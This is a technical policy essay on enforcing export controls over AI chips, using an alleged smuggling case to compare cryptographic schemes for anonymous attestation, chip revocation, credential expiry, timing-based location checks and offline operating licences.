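The indictment describes about $2.5 billion in server purchases in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of US-assembled systems went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". The scheme allegedly used thousands of these dummies to deceive the company's own compliance teams as well as the US authorities. Prosecutors also say that a hair dryer was used to alter labels. Avellar and Grunewald write that a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during one inspection.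 These are allegations, not findings by a court.

If the allegations are true, the scheme relied on inspectors who looked at machines without testing whether they ran. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list sent in advance, and to test whether the equipment runs. A non-working replica has no attestation key, so it cannot add to a count of epoch pseudonyms. If the servers had been required to report, thousands of dummies would have left a shortfall of thousands of reports.

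Inspectors could use the same idea on site without identifying individual chips. They could connect their own computer to the data centre's network and have every chip sign with a base derived from the date and place of the inspection, so that each working chip counts once. The computer would also serve as a landmark and time the replies, which would rule out replies relayed from chips in Shenzhen. The timing wouldn't be precise enough to distinguish a chip in the room from one in a building across town. But if an operator shows the inspectors 1,000 chips and only 936 reply, they know that 64 are broken, switched off or fake, and can have the silent servers opened first.

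## Excluding a chip known by its serial number

Sometimes the regulator learns which chips were diverted from sources outside the attestation protocol. Customs officers may seize a shipment along with its packing list, export papers may contradict each other, or an inspection or roll call in Johor may find certain machines missing. Suppose an informant gives the regulator the serial numbers of all 64 chips. With identifiable attestation, NVIDIA could revoke the 64 certificates the same day. With anonymous attestation, the regulator knows which chips to exclude but cannot make a verifier reject them, because it doesn't have their secret keys, their reports don't show a serial number, and it cannot tell which of the stored signatures are theirs.

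### What the issuer has to record

The issuer can exclude a chip known by its serial number only if it prepared at enrolment, when the chip identified itself and joined the group. Alongside the serial number, the issuer must store a value belonging to the chip's credential that can later be used to recognise or refuse the chip. An issuer that stored only serial numbers cannot correct the omission after the chips have shipped.

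The record should include any other identifier that might reach the regulator, such as the 32 GPU identifiers that Lava found. The issuer could then look up the matching credentials.

Numbers on labels are less reliable, as the Super Micro case suggests. A serial number photographed in Shenzhen may belong to a chip that never left Johor. Before excluding any chip, the regulator should have the 64 listed chips authenticate to a landmark within a few days. Any chip that replies fast enough to show that it is near Singapore can stay in the group.

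### Listing the pseudonym from enrolment

Brickell and Li proposed a method in a patent application, *Apparatus and method for issuer based revocation of direct proof* (2008), which Google Patents lists as abandoned. When a chip joins the group, it gives the issuer a pseudonym

$$K_I = B_I^{f}$$

where $B_I$ is a base derived from the issuer's name and $f$ is the chip's secret key. The issuer stores $K_I$ with the serial number. To exclude the 64 chips, it looks up their pseudonyms and publishes them. From then on, every chip must prove with each signature that its own key did not produce any of the listed pseudonyms.

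The proof works like the one in signature-based revocation, but all the entries share one base, so the chip computes $U$ and $W$ only once and adds one number, $V_i$, for each entry. According to the application, this is about three times faster than signature-based revocation. If the older method takes 10 ms per entry, 64 entries might take about 0.2 seconds instead of 0.6. In a timed location check, the chip would have to do this work before the landmark's random number arrives.

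The application also describes a more efficient method for cases where the user must be excluded but the hardware is still trustworthy, as after a diversion. The chip computes $B_I^{f}$, compares it with the list, and signs a statement that it found no match. The signature stays the same size however long the list. The verifier can rely on the statement as long as the key is still inside the chip and the holder cannot change the firmware that makes the comparison.

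A smuggler who later extracted the key could sign a false statement. To catch this, the verifier can pick some entries at random and ask for the full proof of each. If it picked 8 of the 64 entries each week, it would have a 12.5% chance of catching a false statement in any given week and a 74% chance within ten weeks.

Publishing $K_I$ does not reveal which old reports came from the chip. Those reports used other bases, and under the Diffie-Hellman assumption nobody can match them to $K_I$ without $f$. The issuer can therefore store the pseudonyms of all 10,000 chips without being able to tell which chip made a report, as long as chips never use $B_I$ as the base of a report.

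### A trapdoor for one chip

A regulator may want more than exclusion. If the chips went silent months ago, their old reports could show when they left and from which data centre. Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, in *Traceable Signatures*, describe a scheme that can find them. A group manager, who acts as the issuer, gives each chip a secret number $x$ and keeps a copy. The chip also has a second secret that the manager never learns. Each signature contains

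$$S_1 = g^{k}, \qquad S_2 = g^{xk}$$

where $g$ is a public number and $k$ is a new random number. Anyone who knows $x$ can check whether $S_1^{x} = S_2$, which holds only for signatures by that chip. This makes $x$ the chip's tracing trapdoor. It is not enough to sign in the chip's name, because that also takes the second secret, so neither the manager nor an investigator can frame the chip.

The manager traces the 64 chips by giving their trapdoors to investigators, who can search different batches of stored reports in parallel. All other chips stay anonymous. Libert and Yung point out in *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model* that with ordinary group signatures, finding one member's signatures requires opening everyone's.

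The search is feasible. A year of weekly reports from 10,000 chips contains 520,000 signatures, and checking each against 64 trapdoors takes about 33 million exponentiations. Lueks and colleagues measured about 7,500 similar operations per second on one laptop core. At that rate the search would take 74 minutes, but they used smaller numbers than would be safe today, so a real search might take a day or two on one core. The regulator would then have the last report that each chip sent from Johor, with its date and network address, even if the chip never reported from Shenzhen.

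Kiayias and colleagues note that the manager can also publish a trapdoor, so that verifiers reject every signature that matches it. This requires no extra work from honest chips. But anyone who has collected reports can trace the listed chip's entire past, and deleting the entry doesn't undo this. A chip that the regulator listed by mistake would need a new credential to become anonymous again.

Libert and Yung also mention a variant by Chow in which the trapdoor produces one tag for each signature the member can make. Whoever stores the signatures then only has to look for matching tags. The variant guarantees anonymity only for a fixed number of signatures per member, but that limit matters little for a chip that reports once a week. Five years of reports from 64 chips would need 16,640 tags.

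### A new revocation entry every epoch

The epoch scheme by Lueks and colleagues can exclude a chip by name without letting verifiers search its past. A chip's weekly pseudonym is then $H(e)^{r}$, with the credential's random number $r$ in place of the secret key. Three parties share the records:

- The issuer gives each credential an identifier, which it can store with the chip's serial number. It certifies $r$ without seeing it.
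- The escrow agent stores each identifier with its $r$.
- The revocation authority receives $r$ only for chips that verifiers must reject.

The regulator gets the 64 chips' identifiers from the issuer and takes them to the escrow agent with its evidence. If the agent finds the evidence sufficient, it sends the 64 values of $r$ to the revocation authority. At the start of each week, the authority computes $H(e)^{r}$ for every excluded chip and sends the results to the verifiers, sorted so that an entry's position doesn't link one week's list to the next. A verifier then only has to check whether a report's pseudonym is on the list.

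The weekly list for 64 chips would be about 2 kB. The authority could compute it in about a millisecond at the 50,000 operations per second that Lueks and colleagues reached with a faster type of group. Honest chips do no extra work if they already send epoch pseudonyms so that the regulator can count the chips.

A verifier cannot use this week's list on last week's reports, because the base was different. Lueks and colleagues prove this assuming the revocation authority keeps the values of $r$ secret. They also show that the owner of a lost card can avoid trusting the authority by computing the entries for all remaining epochs and handing over only those. The escrow agent could do the same for a diverted chip. If credentials last a year, it would deliver at most 52 entries per chip, or 3,328 for all 64, and the authority would never see $r$.

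The escrow agent could also compute entries for chosen weeks in the past. If the informant says that the chips left Johor in March, the entries for March would identify their last reports without identifying their reports from the rest of the year. The paper describes neither use of the agent, but both follow from the way the authority computes its lists.

### Removing a chip from the valid set

Pseudonyms, trapdoors and epoch entries tell verifiers what to reject. An accumulator is a single number that represents all the chips still in the group, and each chip proves that it is one of them. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002), in *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials*, put a different prime number $m$ into each credential. The issuer stores it with the serial number and publishes

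$$v = u^{m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n} \bmod N$$

where $u$ is a public number and $N$ is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows. Each chip also receives a witness $w$, which is $u$ raised to the product of all the other chips' primes, so that $w^{m} = v$. When it signs, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it knows such an $m$ and $w$. The issuer can remove all 64 chips at once:

1. It looks up their primes and multiplies them to get $d$.
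2. It uses the secret factors of $N$ to compute the new value $v'$, for which $(v')^{d} = v$, and publishes $v'$ and $d$.
3. Each remaining chip finds whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with $am + bd = 1$, and computes its new witness as $w^{b}(v')^{a}$.

A removed chip cannot do the last step. Its own prime divides $d$, so no suitable $a$ and $b$ exist.

A small example uses remainders after division by 77, with $u = 4$, the prime 11 for an honest chip and 13 for a diverted chip. The accumulator is $4^{11 \times 13}$, which leaves remainder 9, and the honest chip's witness is $4^{13}$, which leaves 53. After the issuer removes 13, the accumulator is 37. The honest chip updates its witness to 4, which is valid because $4^{11}$ leaves 37. With numbers of realistic size, the diverted chip cannot find a witness for the new accumulator unless someone solves a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

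Even someone who knows a removed chip's prime cannot use it to find the chip's old reports, because the proofs hide the prime. The disadvantage is that all 9,936 remaining chips must update their witnesses, though each needs only one update for the whole batch of removals. A chip that was switched off for six months has to process every change it missed before it can attest again. In this scheme, adding new chips also changes the accumulator, so a shipment to Thailand would require chips in Johor to update their witnesses if both countries' chips were in one group.

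Later work makes accumulators more practical. *Accumulators with Applications to Anonymity-Preserving Revocation* (Baldimtsi, Camenisch and colleagues, 2017) proposes Braavos, a new version that minimizes communication. Ringers (2023) shows that the limits Camenisch and Lysyanskaya placed on the accumulated numbers are stricter than anonymous credentials need. Without those limits, accumulators can work alongside credentials on elliptic curves of ordinary size.

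### From 64 chips to 450,000

| Method | Stored for each chip | Published to exclude the 64 | Who can find their old reports | Work for honest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-based revocation | Pseudonym $K_I$ | 64 pseudonyms | Nobody without the chip's key | A check or proof with every signature |
| Traceable signatures | Trapdoor $x$ | 64 trapdoors | Anyone who has the reports | None |
| Epoch entries | Number $r$, held by the escrow agent | 64 new entries each week | The escrow agent, and the revocation authority if it has $r$ | None |
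| Accumulator | Prime $m$ | A new accumulator value and the product of 64 primes | Nobody without the chip's secrets | An update after every change |

With any of these methods, the regulator can exclude the 64 chips without receiving a report from Shenzhen. The holder cannot prevent this by keeping the chips offline, though the exclusion has no effect until a chip tries to attest again. The issuer must also refuse to give the listed chips new credentials.

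All four methods are fast enough for 64 chips, but they differ more as the list gets longer. If it held all the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, the full proof in issuer-based revocation would take about 25 minutes per signature. The simpler method, in which the chip compares one number with the list, would still be quick. An epoch list would be about 14 MB a week. Lueks and colleagues had lists of this length in mind, since Belgium's electronic identity cards have a revocation list of more than 375,000 credentials. An accumulator would stay the same size, but honest chips would have to process every removal.

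### Could the issuer trace every chip?

Nobody knows at enrolment which chips smugglers will divert, so the issuer has to keep a record for every chip. Operators could object that an issuer able to exclude 64 chips by serial number could also trace the other 9,936.

They would be right about traceable signatures. The manager has every chip's trapdoor and can test stored reports without the operators ever finding out. The scheme protects members against false accusations by the manager, but it doesn't stop the manager from tracing them out of curiosity.

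In the epoch scheme, the issuer cannot trace chips alone because it never sees $r$. The escrow agent can link a chip's reports if a verifier supplies them, but it needs the issuer's records to match them to a serial number. This separation protects operators only while the issuer and escrow agent don't collude. Splitting $r$ would make collusion harder. If BIS, NVIDIA and a Malaysian agency held random shares with $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 = r$, each could raise $H(e)$ to its own share, and the product of the three results would be $H(e)^{r}$. None would hold $r$ itself, and each could refuse a search that the evidence didn't justify. Lueks and colleagues don't propose this, but it requires only the rule for multiplying powers.

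With issuer-based revocation or an accumulator, the stored values don't identify any report, so the issuer would have to test a chip that is still answering challenges. The issuer could use the same halving search that works against signature-based revocation, with enrolment records instead of old reports, and would learn the chip's serial number after at most 14 challenges.

The patent application suggests several defences. A chip could limit the number of entries it accepts, and with a limit of 100 the same search could take more than 100 challenges. The chip could also require proof that whoever sends a list has permission to use it, in addition to checking the revocation authority's signature. In the application's example of a driving licence, a bar may check for lost licences, but only an authorised officer may use the list of people wanted by the police. The chip could also record each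 list's version, when it arrived and who authorised its use, so that the chip's owner can look for improper lists.

These defences are weak if the issuer is also the revocation authority and operators rarely read the records. A public log would be stronger, because chips would refuse any list or accumulator value without proof that it was in the log, and the issuer could not show one chip a special version. Anyone who read the log would notice a list of 5,000 pseudonyms. The public archive that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya use for accumulator updates is already close to such a log. However, a log would expose only tracing that requires the issuer to publish something. It would not reveal a manager who tests old reports with a stored trapdoor, or an escrow agent who computes pseudonyms in private.

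For a regulator that only wants to exclude the 64 chips, issuer-based revocation with a public log is probably the best choice, because it gives the issuer the least power over everyone else. If the regulator also needs the chips' last reports from Johor, epoch entries with a divided $r$ would be better, but operators would have to trust at least one custodian to refuse improper searches.

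## Letting the credential expire

To exclude a chip, the regulator has so far needed a signature from Shenzhen or a serial number, and usually a list that verifiers consult. A credential with an expiry date needs none of these. The issuer makes each credential valid for a fixed time $T$ and replaces it only if the chip shows that it is still in an allowed place. With $T$ set to 30 days, this works as follows:

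1. The issuer signs a credential that includes an expiry date, such as 31 October.
2. In every attestation, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it holds a credential whose date has not passed.
3. When the date comes, the chip asks for a new credential and answers a landmark in Singapore.
4. If the reply arrives within the 13 ms that rule out China, the issuer signs a credential valid until 30 November.
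5. If no such reply arrives, the issuer does nothing, and from 1 November verifiers reject the chip.

Suppose smugglers move the 64 chips on the night of 10 October and keep them offline. The chips never request new credentials, and their old ones expire at the end of the month. If a good-faith buyer leaves the reporting software running, the chips do request new credentials, but the issuer refuses because a reply from Shenzhen takes at least 17 ms, which is too slow. The chips get no new credentials in either case, so the holder gains nothing by blocking messages.

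Non-renewal also suits location checks based on timing. A fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark, which is what renewal requires. If a chip doesn't reply, nobody has to establish that it is in China, or even that anyone diverted it, before letting its credential expire.

The chip doesn't need a clock. The verifier checks the credential's expiry date against its own clock, so the holder can't extend the credential by setting the date back. The verifier also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, which prevents the holder from reusing an old signature.

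The method has the same gaps as the location proof. A prohibited company that rents chips in Singapore can renew their credentials indefinitely. A holder who needs valid attestations in Shenzhen could also fly the chips to Singapore once a month, renew there and fly them back, though a shorter $T$ would make this more expensive.

### Renewal with and without a name

In identified renewal, the chip signs its request with its ordinary certificate, so on 1 November the issuer knows which serial numbers have lapsed. At the outage rate assumed earlier, there are about 74 of them.

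The issuer can also refuse to renew the credential of a chip that an informant has reported. A revocation list then needs to contain the chip only until that credential expires. If smugglers took 450,000 chips over two years, a list that dropped each entry after a month would contain about 19,000 at a time.

But identified renewal is in effect a monthly roll call, with the same loss of privacy for honest operators.

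Anonymous renewal avoids this by letting the chip exchange each old credential once without giving its serial number. The chip's epoch pseudonym can enforce the limit, with the renewal period as the epoch:

1. The chip shows its pseudonym $H(e)^{f}$ and proves that it holds an old credential for the same secret key $f$.
2. It includes the pseudonym in its timed reply to the landmark, so that another chip cannot answer for it.
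3. The issuer checks that nobody has renewed under this pseudonym in the current period.
4. It signs a new credential for $f$ without seeing $f$.

The issuer learns that 9,926 of the 10,000 chips renewed, but not which ones. Without the limit on renewals, one chip in Johor could renew 65 times and hide the 64 absences. If the network loses the new credential on its way to the chip, the chip can request it again under the same pseudonym, and the issuer should resend its response instead of refusing. Nobody seems to have published this exchange for AI chips, but it needs only the epoch pseudonym and the blind issuing that DAA already uses.

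If renewal is anonymous, the issuer cannot recognise a diverted chip's renewal request, even when the regulator knows the chip's serial number. The issuer therefore also needs one of the methods for excluding a chip by its serial number.

Later attestations can stay anonymous with either kind of renewal, because the blind issuing and the zero-knowledge proof work as before. An issuer that recorded the serial number at renewal still cannot recognise the chip's next signature. *Comparative Evaluation of PKI and DAA-based Architectures for V2X Communication Security* (Angelogianni, Krontiris and Giannetsos) describes the same separation for cars. The issuer knows which vehicle is joining but certifies its key blindly, so other vehicles cannot trace later pseudonyms back to that vehicle.

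A credential's expiry date could help a verifier identify the chip that signed an attestation. If the dates of 10,000 chips were spread evenly over 30 days and each attestation revealed the signer's date, the verifier could narrow the signer down to about 333 chips. A dishonest issuer could single out one chip by giving it a date that no other chip has. Publishing one date for the whole group prevents both, and the operator can check that its chips received that date. The issuer must also sign all the credentials with the same key, because a chip whose credential was signed with a different key could be identified by that key.

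Identified renewal does little to protect operators' anonymity from the issuer, because network addresses can link renewals to anonymous reports. If the issuer sees 1,000 named chips renew from one address in Johor, it can guess whose anonymous reports come from that address for the rest of the month. Identified renewal still protects operators from other verifiers, such as cloud customers.

### How long a moved chip stays valid

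If a chip renews its credential every $T$ days and someone diverts it at a random moment, the remaining validity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$ days, so it averages $T/2$. With $T$ at 30 days, a diverted chip keeps a valid credential for 15 days on average and 30 at most. Smugglers who know the schedule can divert chips just after a renewal and get nearly the full 30 days.

A network fault on the renewal date would exclude legitimate chips if the schedule had no slack. The issuer can allow a grace period of $g$ days after the expiry date, which adds $g$ days to both the average and the maximum time before a diverted chip is excluded. With a week's grace, those times are 22 and 37 days. Letting chips renew up to a week before the common date has the same effect if they all renew as early as they can.

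Now suppose that an honest chip goes offline at a random moment for $L$ days. It lapses if the outage outlasts its remaining validity, which has the probability

$$P = \frac{L - g}{T},$$

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. The table applies the formula to a short network outage, a longer one and a six-week repair.

| Lifetime $T$ | Grace $g$ | Valid after a random move: average / longest | Lapses in a 3-day outage | Lapses in a 10-day outage | Lapses in a 42-day repair |
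|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | 3.5 / 7 days | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 3 days | 6.5 / 10 days | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | none | 15 / 30 days | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 30 days | 7 days | 22 / 37 days | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 90 days | none | 45 / 90 days | 3% | 11% | 47% |

No choice of $T$ and $g$ helps honest operators without also helping smugglers. When a chip stops contacting the issuer, the issuer cannot tell whether it is being repaired or has been smuggled to Shenzhen. A rule that guarantees a chip will stay valid through a six-week repair therefore also guarantees a diverted chip six weeks of validity.

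The two cases differ only once the repaired chip is back in Johor, where it can answer the landmark and rejoin within minutes. It need not give its serial number. If its reply is fast, the issuer could replace its expired credential with a new one, because the expired one still shows that the chip once belonged to the group. The regulator might limit this to credentials that expired less than six months ago and have chips that were away longer identify themselves.

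When rejoining is easy, most lapses by honest operators do little harm. A dead chip or a server in storage does not need a credential. The operator is harmed only if a working chip has to attest while it cannot reach a landmark, for example when a cloud provider's customers check attestations during a cable fault. The worst case is a failure of the landmark itself on the renewal date, which could exclude all 10,000 chips at once. The issuer should therefore use several landmarks and be able to postpone the renewal date for all chips.

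Renewal is harder in vehicle networks because cars lack a constant connection, so they carry a large stock of certificates to make sure they never run out. According to Angelogianni and colleagues, the European system for certifying vehicles' messages excludes a misbehaving vehicle by denying it new certificates, but the vehicle can keep sending messages for weeks or even months until its stock runs out. The US design includes the idea of storing three years' worth in advance. A diverted chip with three years of credentials could be used in Shenzhen for three years before a refusal to renew them had any effect, so each new credential should run only to the next common date.

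A data centre has a more reliable connection than a car. The Johor licence already requires a weekly report with evidence of location, and that report could double as a renewal request. For 10,000 chips, that is about one renewal a minute. A credential lifetime of one week with three days' grace therefore looks workable, as long as chips can rejoin automatically. Where connections are less reliable, 30 days would be safer.

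### Ordering a component to revoke itself

Of the schemes already worked out, self-revocation is the closest to non-renewal. Researchers developed it for cars that broadcast signed messages about their speed, position and road hazards. The cars sign under pseudonyms, which they change regularly so that nobody can track them. A trusted component, such as a TPM, keeps the signing keys, while the car's ordinary computer handles all communication. A dishonest owner who controls that computer is in much the same position as the holder of a diverted chip. The key is intact and the owner can't reach it, but the owner decides which messages get through.

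*REWIRE* (Förster, Löhr and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to exclude such a car without the revocation authority learning its identity. The authority broadcasts a request that names the pseudonym behind an offending message. Only the component that holds this pseudonym responds, by revoking all of its owner's relevant pseudonyms.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation on the Road* (Larsen, Giannetsos and colleagues, 2021) describes a version built on DAA and run on real TPMs. The TPM has a 64-bit register that its host computer cannot tamper with. One bit stands for the car's DAA key and each of the others for a pseudonym. The authority sets a bit by sending a signed order, after which the TPM refuses to use the corresponding key. Setting the DAA key's bit disables everything. An order takes about a third of a second to carry out, whether it covers one pseudonym or all of them. For comparison,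 the paper cites a measurement of signature-based revocation in which one attestation against a list of 200 signatures took 24.4 seconds on an older mobile processor.

The owner can drop the order before it reaches the component, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge. REWIRE tried to prevent this with regular keep-alive messages. If the component receives nothing for a long time, it deletes its credentials. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, object that an owner can let the keep-alives through and drop only the orders. Whitefield, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols*, examined REWIRE with Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols by formal proof. They found two flaws, but their analysis didn't cover blocked orders.

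Larsen and colleagues sketch a stricter rule. The authority sends only one signed message per time slot, either an ordinary heartbeat or a revocation order, so dropping an order leaves a gap. But cars lose their signal in tunnels, and a component that tolerates a few gaps for that reason will also tolerate one the owner creates by dropping an order. The component also needs a trustworthy clock to notice a gap, and Scopelliti and colleagues point out that such components generally don't have one.

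### A heartbeat that sets the clock

The design by Scopelliti and colleagues repeats each order for a while and uses the same message to tell the component the time. The authority regularly sends out a heartbeat with a timestamp $t_{hb}$, a list of the pseudonyms awaiting revocation, and a signature over both. The component keeps its own time, $now$, which advances only when it processes a heartbeat. With a tolerance $T_v$, for example 30 seconds, it does the following:

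1. It checks the signature, and discards the heartbeat if $t_{hb} < now - T_v$.
2. If $t_{hb} > now + T_v$, it has missed too much and revokes itself.
3. If one of its own pseudonyms is on the list, it revokes itself.
4. Otherwise it sets $now$ to the later of $now$ and $t_{hb}$.

The component stamps every outgoing message with $now$, and other cars reject a message if its stamp is more than $T_v$ behind their own time. An owner who forwards the heartbeat to the component triggers the revocation. If the owner drops the heartbeat, the component's time stops advancing and other cars soon reject its messages as too old.

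Suppose the authority revokes a pseudonym at 12:00:00 and the owner drops every heartbeat from then on. The component can never stamp a message later than 12:00:00. Another car accepts that stamp until its own time passes 12:00:30. That car's time may itself be up to 30 seconds behind the authority's, so the last message could get through at 12:01:00. The longest possible delay is therefore

$$T_{\text{eff}} = 2T_v .$$

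The owner might also wait until the pseudonym drops off the list and then pass on a new heartbeat. Step 2 prevents this, because by then the heartbeat is more than $T_v$ ahead of the component's time. Each pseudonym therefore needs to stay on the list only for $T_v$, which keeps the list short.

Scopelliti and colleagues used Tamarin to verify two properties for any value of $T_v$. No car accepts a message from a revoked component once the car's own time is more than $T_v$ past the moment of revocation. A revoked component cannot process a heartbeat stamped more than $T_v$ after that moment. The $2T_v$ limit follows from the first property only if an honest car's time never falls more than $T_v$ behind the authority's, which the main model assumes. Tamarin proved the $2T_v$ limit directly for a variant in which all components have perfectly synchronised clocks. The models leave out enrolment,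 so they don't show that a revoked car cannot join again.

The researchers also simulated 400 cars on a server cluster, a tenth of them malicious, with $T_v$ at 30 seconds and a limit of 60. They made the network deliberately bad, so that only a fifth of the heartbeats arrived without delay. Across more than 600 revocations in each scenario, they measured the time until an honest car last accepted a message from the revoked pseudonym:

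- When the car's computer passed on every heartbeat, the median was 17 seconds.
- When it dropped the heartbeats that listed its own pseudonyms, the median rose to 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40.
- When the receiving cars also checked messages against the latest list, the median against the same attacker fell to 20 seconds.

These figures exclude pseudonyms that had stopped transmitting before the authority revoked them. In another test, the heartbeats were encrypted, so the attacker had to guess which ones to drop. Many malicious components then lost synchronisation and revoked themselves before any revocation order came. No honest car lost synchronisation permanently.

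The overhead was small. In a statistical model with 800 pseudonyms, where attackers made up a fifth of the network, the list stayed below 17 entries 99.99% of the time. The heartbeats needed about 12 kbit/s at worst.

### A car needs listeners

A chip's renewal resembles a heartbeat, but the issuer cannot broadcast it, because anyone in Singapore could forward the broadcast to Shenzhen and keep a diverted chip's time up to date. Receiving the broadcast would show that the chip has a connection, but not where it is. The issuer therefore has to give each chip its own message in return for a fast reply. The time limit is simpler for chips, because a verifier has its own clock and sends a fresh challenge. A diverted chip's attestations fail after at most $T$ plus the grace period, without the factor of two.

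Both designs have trouble with long absences. In their conference slides, Scopelliti and colleagues list the need for continuous connectivity as a limitation, since a car that is offline for longer than $T_v$ has to authenticate to the infrastructure again. Readmission is harder for cars than for chips, because a car excluded for false hazard warnings could rejoin and send more. Keeping it out means linking its pseudonym to its permanent identity, which conflicts with privacy, and the paper leaves this problem to future work. A lapsed chip was missing only a location proof, so a new proof is enough to readmit it.

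The comparison with cars fails because some chip holders don't need valid credentials. Scopelliti and colleagues count a car as revoked once its component's time has stopped for good, even though the component still works and will sign whatever the owner asks. This is reasonable for cars, since an owner who wants to cause a traffic jam with false reports needs other cars to believe them. A buyer in Shenzhen whose customers check attestations also needs to be believed, but a company that trains its own models on the chips does not, and it can continue training after its credentials expire.

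A trusted clock inside the chip would not change this by itself. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a variant in which the component measures the time since its last heartbeat and revokes itself once $T_v$ has passed. It then stops signing even if the owner has disconnected it completely, but a GPU can multiply matrices without its attestation key. For expiry to matter in Shenzhen, it would have to apply to something the chip needs in order to compute, such as an operating licence. The chip would also need a clock that runs without heartbeats, because otherwise the owner could stop the clock by unplugging the network cable, and the licence would never expire.

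## What exclusion changes for the chip

Revocation and expiry both make verifiers reject a chip's attestations. The effect on the holder depends on whether they need attestation, and for what. They may not need it at all, or they may need it for certain services or customers, or to run the chip.

### Nothing depends on attestation

Today's AI chips compute whether or not anyone accepts their attestations, and location checks alone wouldn't change this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, assures chip buyers in *The Chip Security Act* that a chip with ping-based verification would keep running AI workloads as designed, even if somebody moved it.

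A holder who trains its own models would therefore lose no computing time if the 64 chips in Shenzhen were revoked. The chips might lose some resale value, since a second-hand buyer who plans to rent them out may check the revocation list, though one who only wants the computing power has no reason to.

### Some services depend on it

Suppose the holder rents out the 64 chips for $2 per chip-hour and keeps them fully booked, earning about $1.1 million a year. Half of that income comes from customers who check attestations, and they leave after a revocation. If the holder replaces them with customers who don't check but pay 20% less, it loses about $110,000 a year, a tenth of its income. The revocation costs the holder only the extra that customers will pay for attested machines, which may be small when chips are scarce.

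The manufacturer could also refuse software updates to excluded chips. But if the same file works on every chip of a model, the holder can get a copy from someone else. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to encrypt each update so that only a chip with a valid credential could unlock it. Even then, the 64 chips would keep running their old software without new security fixes, which matter less on a closed network.

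Losing access to repairs would matter even less. A fleet of 64 chips would lose about one chip every three and a half years at the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

NVIDIA's latest compliance measure also depends on a service relationship. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the results are for Commerce Department audits, and NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

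TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program on the customer's servers. It reads operating data without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It supports Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two.

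If the operator in Johor sold 64 chips that it had enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, they would disappear from its records, and NVIDIA could ask where they went. The new holder could delete the program and keep using the chips. Any penalty would fall on the operator, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed one. The penalty may involve commercial privileges, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

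### Operation depends on a licence

An operating licence is a signed permission that the chip needs to run at full performance. The chip itself checks the licence, and needs a new one when the old one runs out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes such mechanisms, describes a January 2024 proposal by the research organisation RAND for "offline licensing", in which each licence would allow a limited amount of processing and the user would have to renew it periodically. In the same year, James Petrie, a compute security expert, proposed a version that relies on firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

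"Offline" means that the chip can check its licence without a network connection. It still has to contact a landmark for each renewal if the licence depends on location. For the chips in Johor, this could work as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and stores it. It signs this number together with the landmark's challenge.
2. If the reply arrives within the 13 ms that rule out China, the issuer signs a licence containing the chip's number and an allowance, such as 14 days of running time.
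3. The chip checks the issuer's signature and its own number, then deletes the number so that nobody can load the same licence twice.
4. It sets its allowance to 14 days, replacing whatever was left. An operator therefore cannot stockpile licences before a diversion.
5. It deducts the time it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, it slows down or stops.

If smugglers disconnect the 64 chips, they receive no new licences and their allowances run out. As with non-renewal, the regulator doesn't need to know that anyone moved the chips. The scheme also works with anonymous attestation, because the licence contains only a random number and no serial number. A chip in Johor cannot obtain a licence for one in Shenzhen, since each chip accepts only a licence containing its own number.

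Counting running time also removes the need for a trusted clock, because the counter has to advance only while the chip is working. The counter must keep its value through a power cut, or the holder could restore the full allowance by restarting. The chip should also deduct each hour before it begins. Otherwise, a holder could avoid the deduction indefinitely by cutting the power after 59 minutes and restarting.

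The allowance could instead be an amount of computation. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 14 days at full speed come to

$$10^{15} \times 14 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. An idle chip would then use up none of its allowance. A holder in Shenzhen could make the licence last longer by running the chip slowly, but would get no more work out of it.

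With either kind of allowance, a chip that is switched off for a six-week repair doesn't lose its licence, as it might lose a credential with an expiry date. Network outages still force a trade-off. Suppose that chips run without a break, receive an allowance of $A$ days and renew every $R$ days. Just before a renewal, a chip has $A - R$ days left. An honest site can therefore always survive an outage of that length, and a diverted chip can run for anything between $A - R$ and $A$ days. With weekly renewal, the figures are:

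| Allowance | Outage an honest site always survives | Running time left to a diverted chip: average / longest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | 3.5 / 7 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 10.5 / 14 days |
| 30 days | 23 days | 26.5 / 30 days |
| 90 days | 83 days | 86.5 / 90 days |

With a 14-day allowance, the holder in Shenzhen would get at most 4% of the computing the 64 chips could do in a year.

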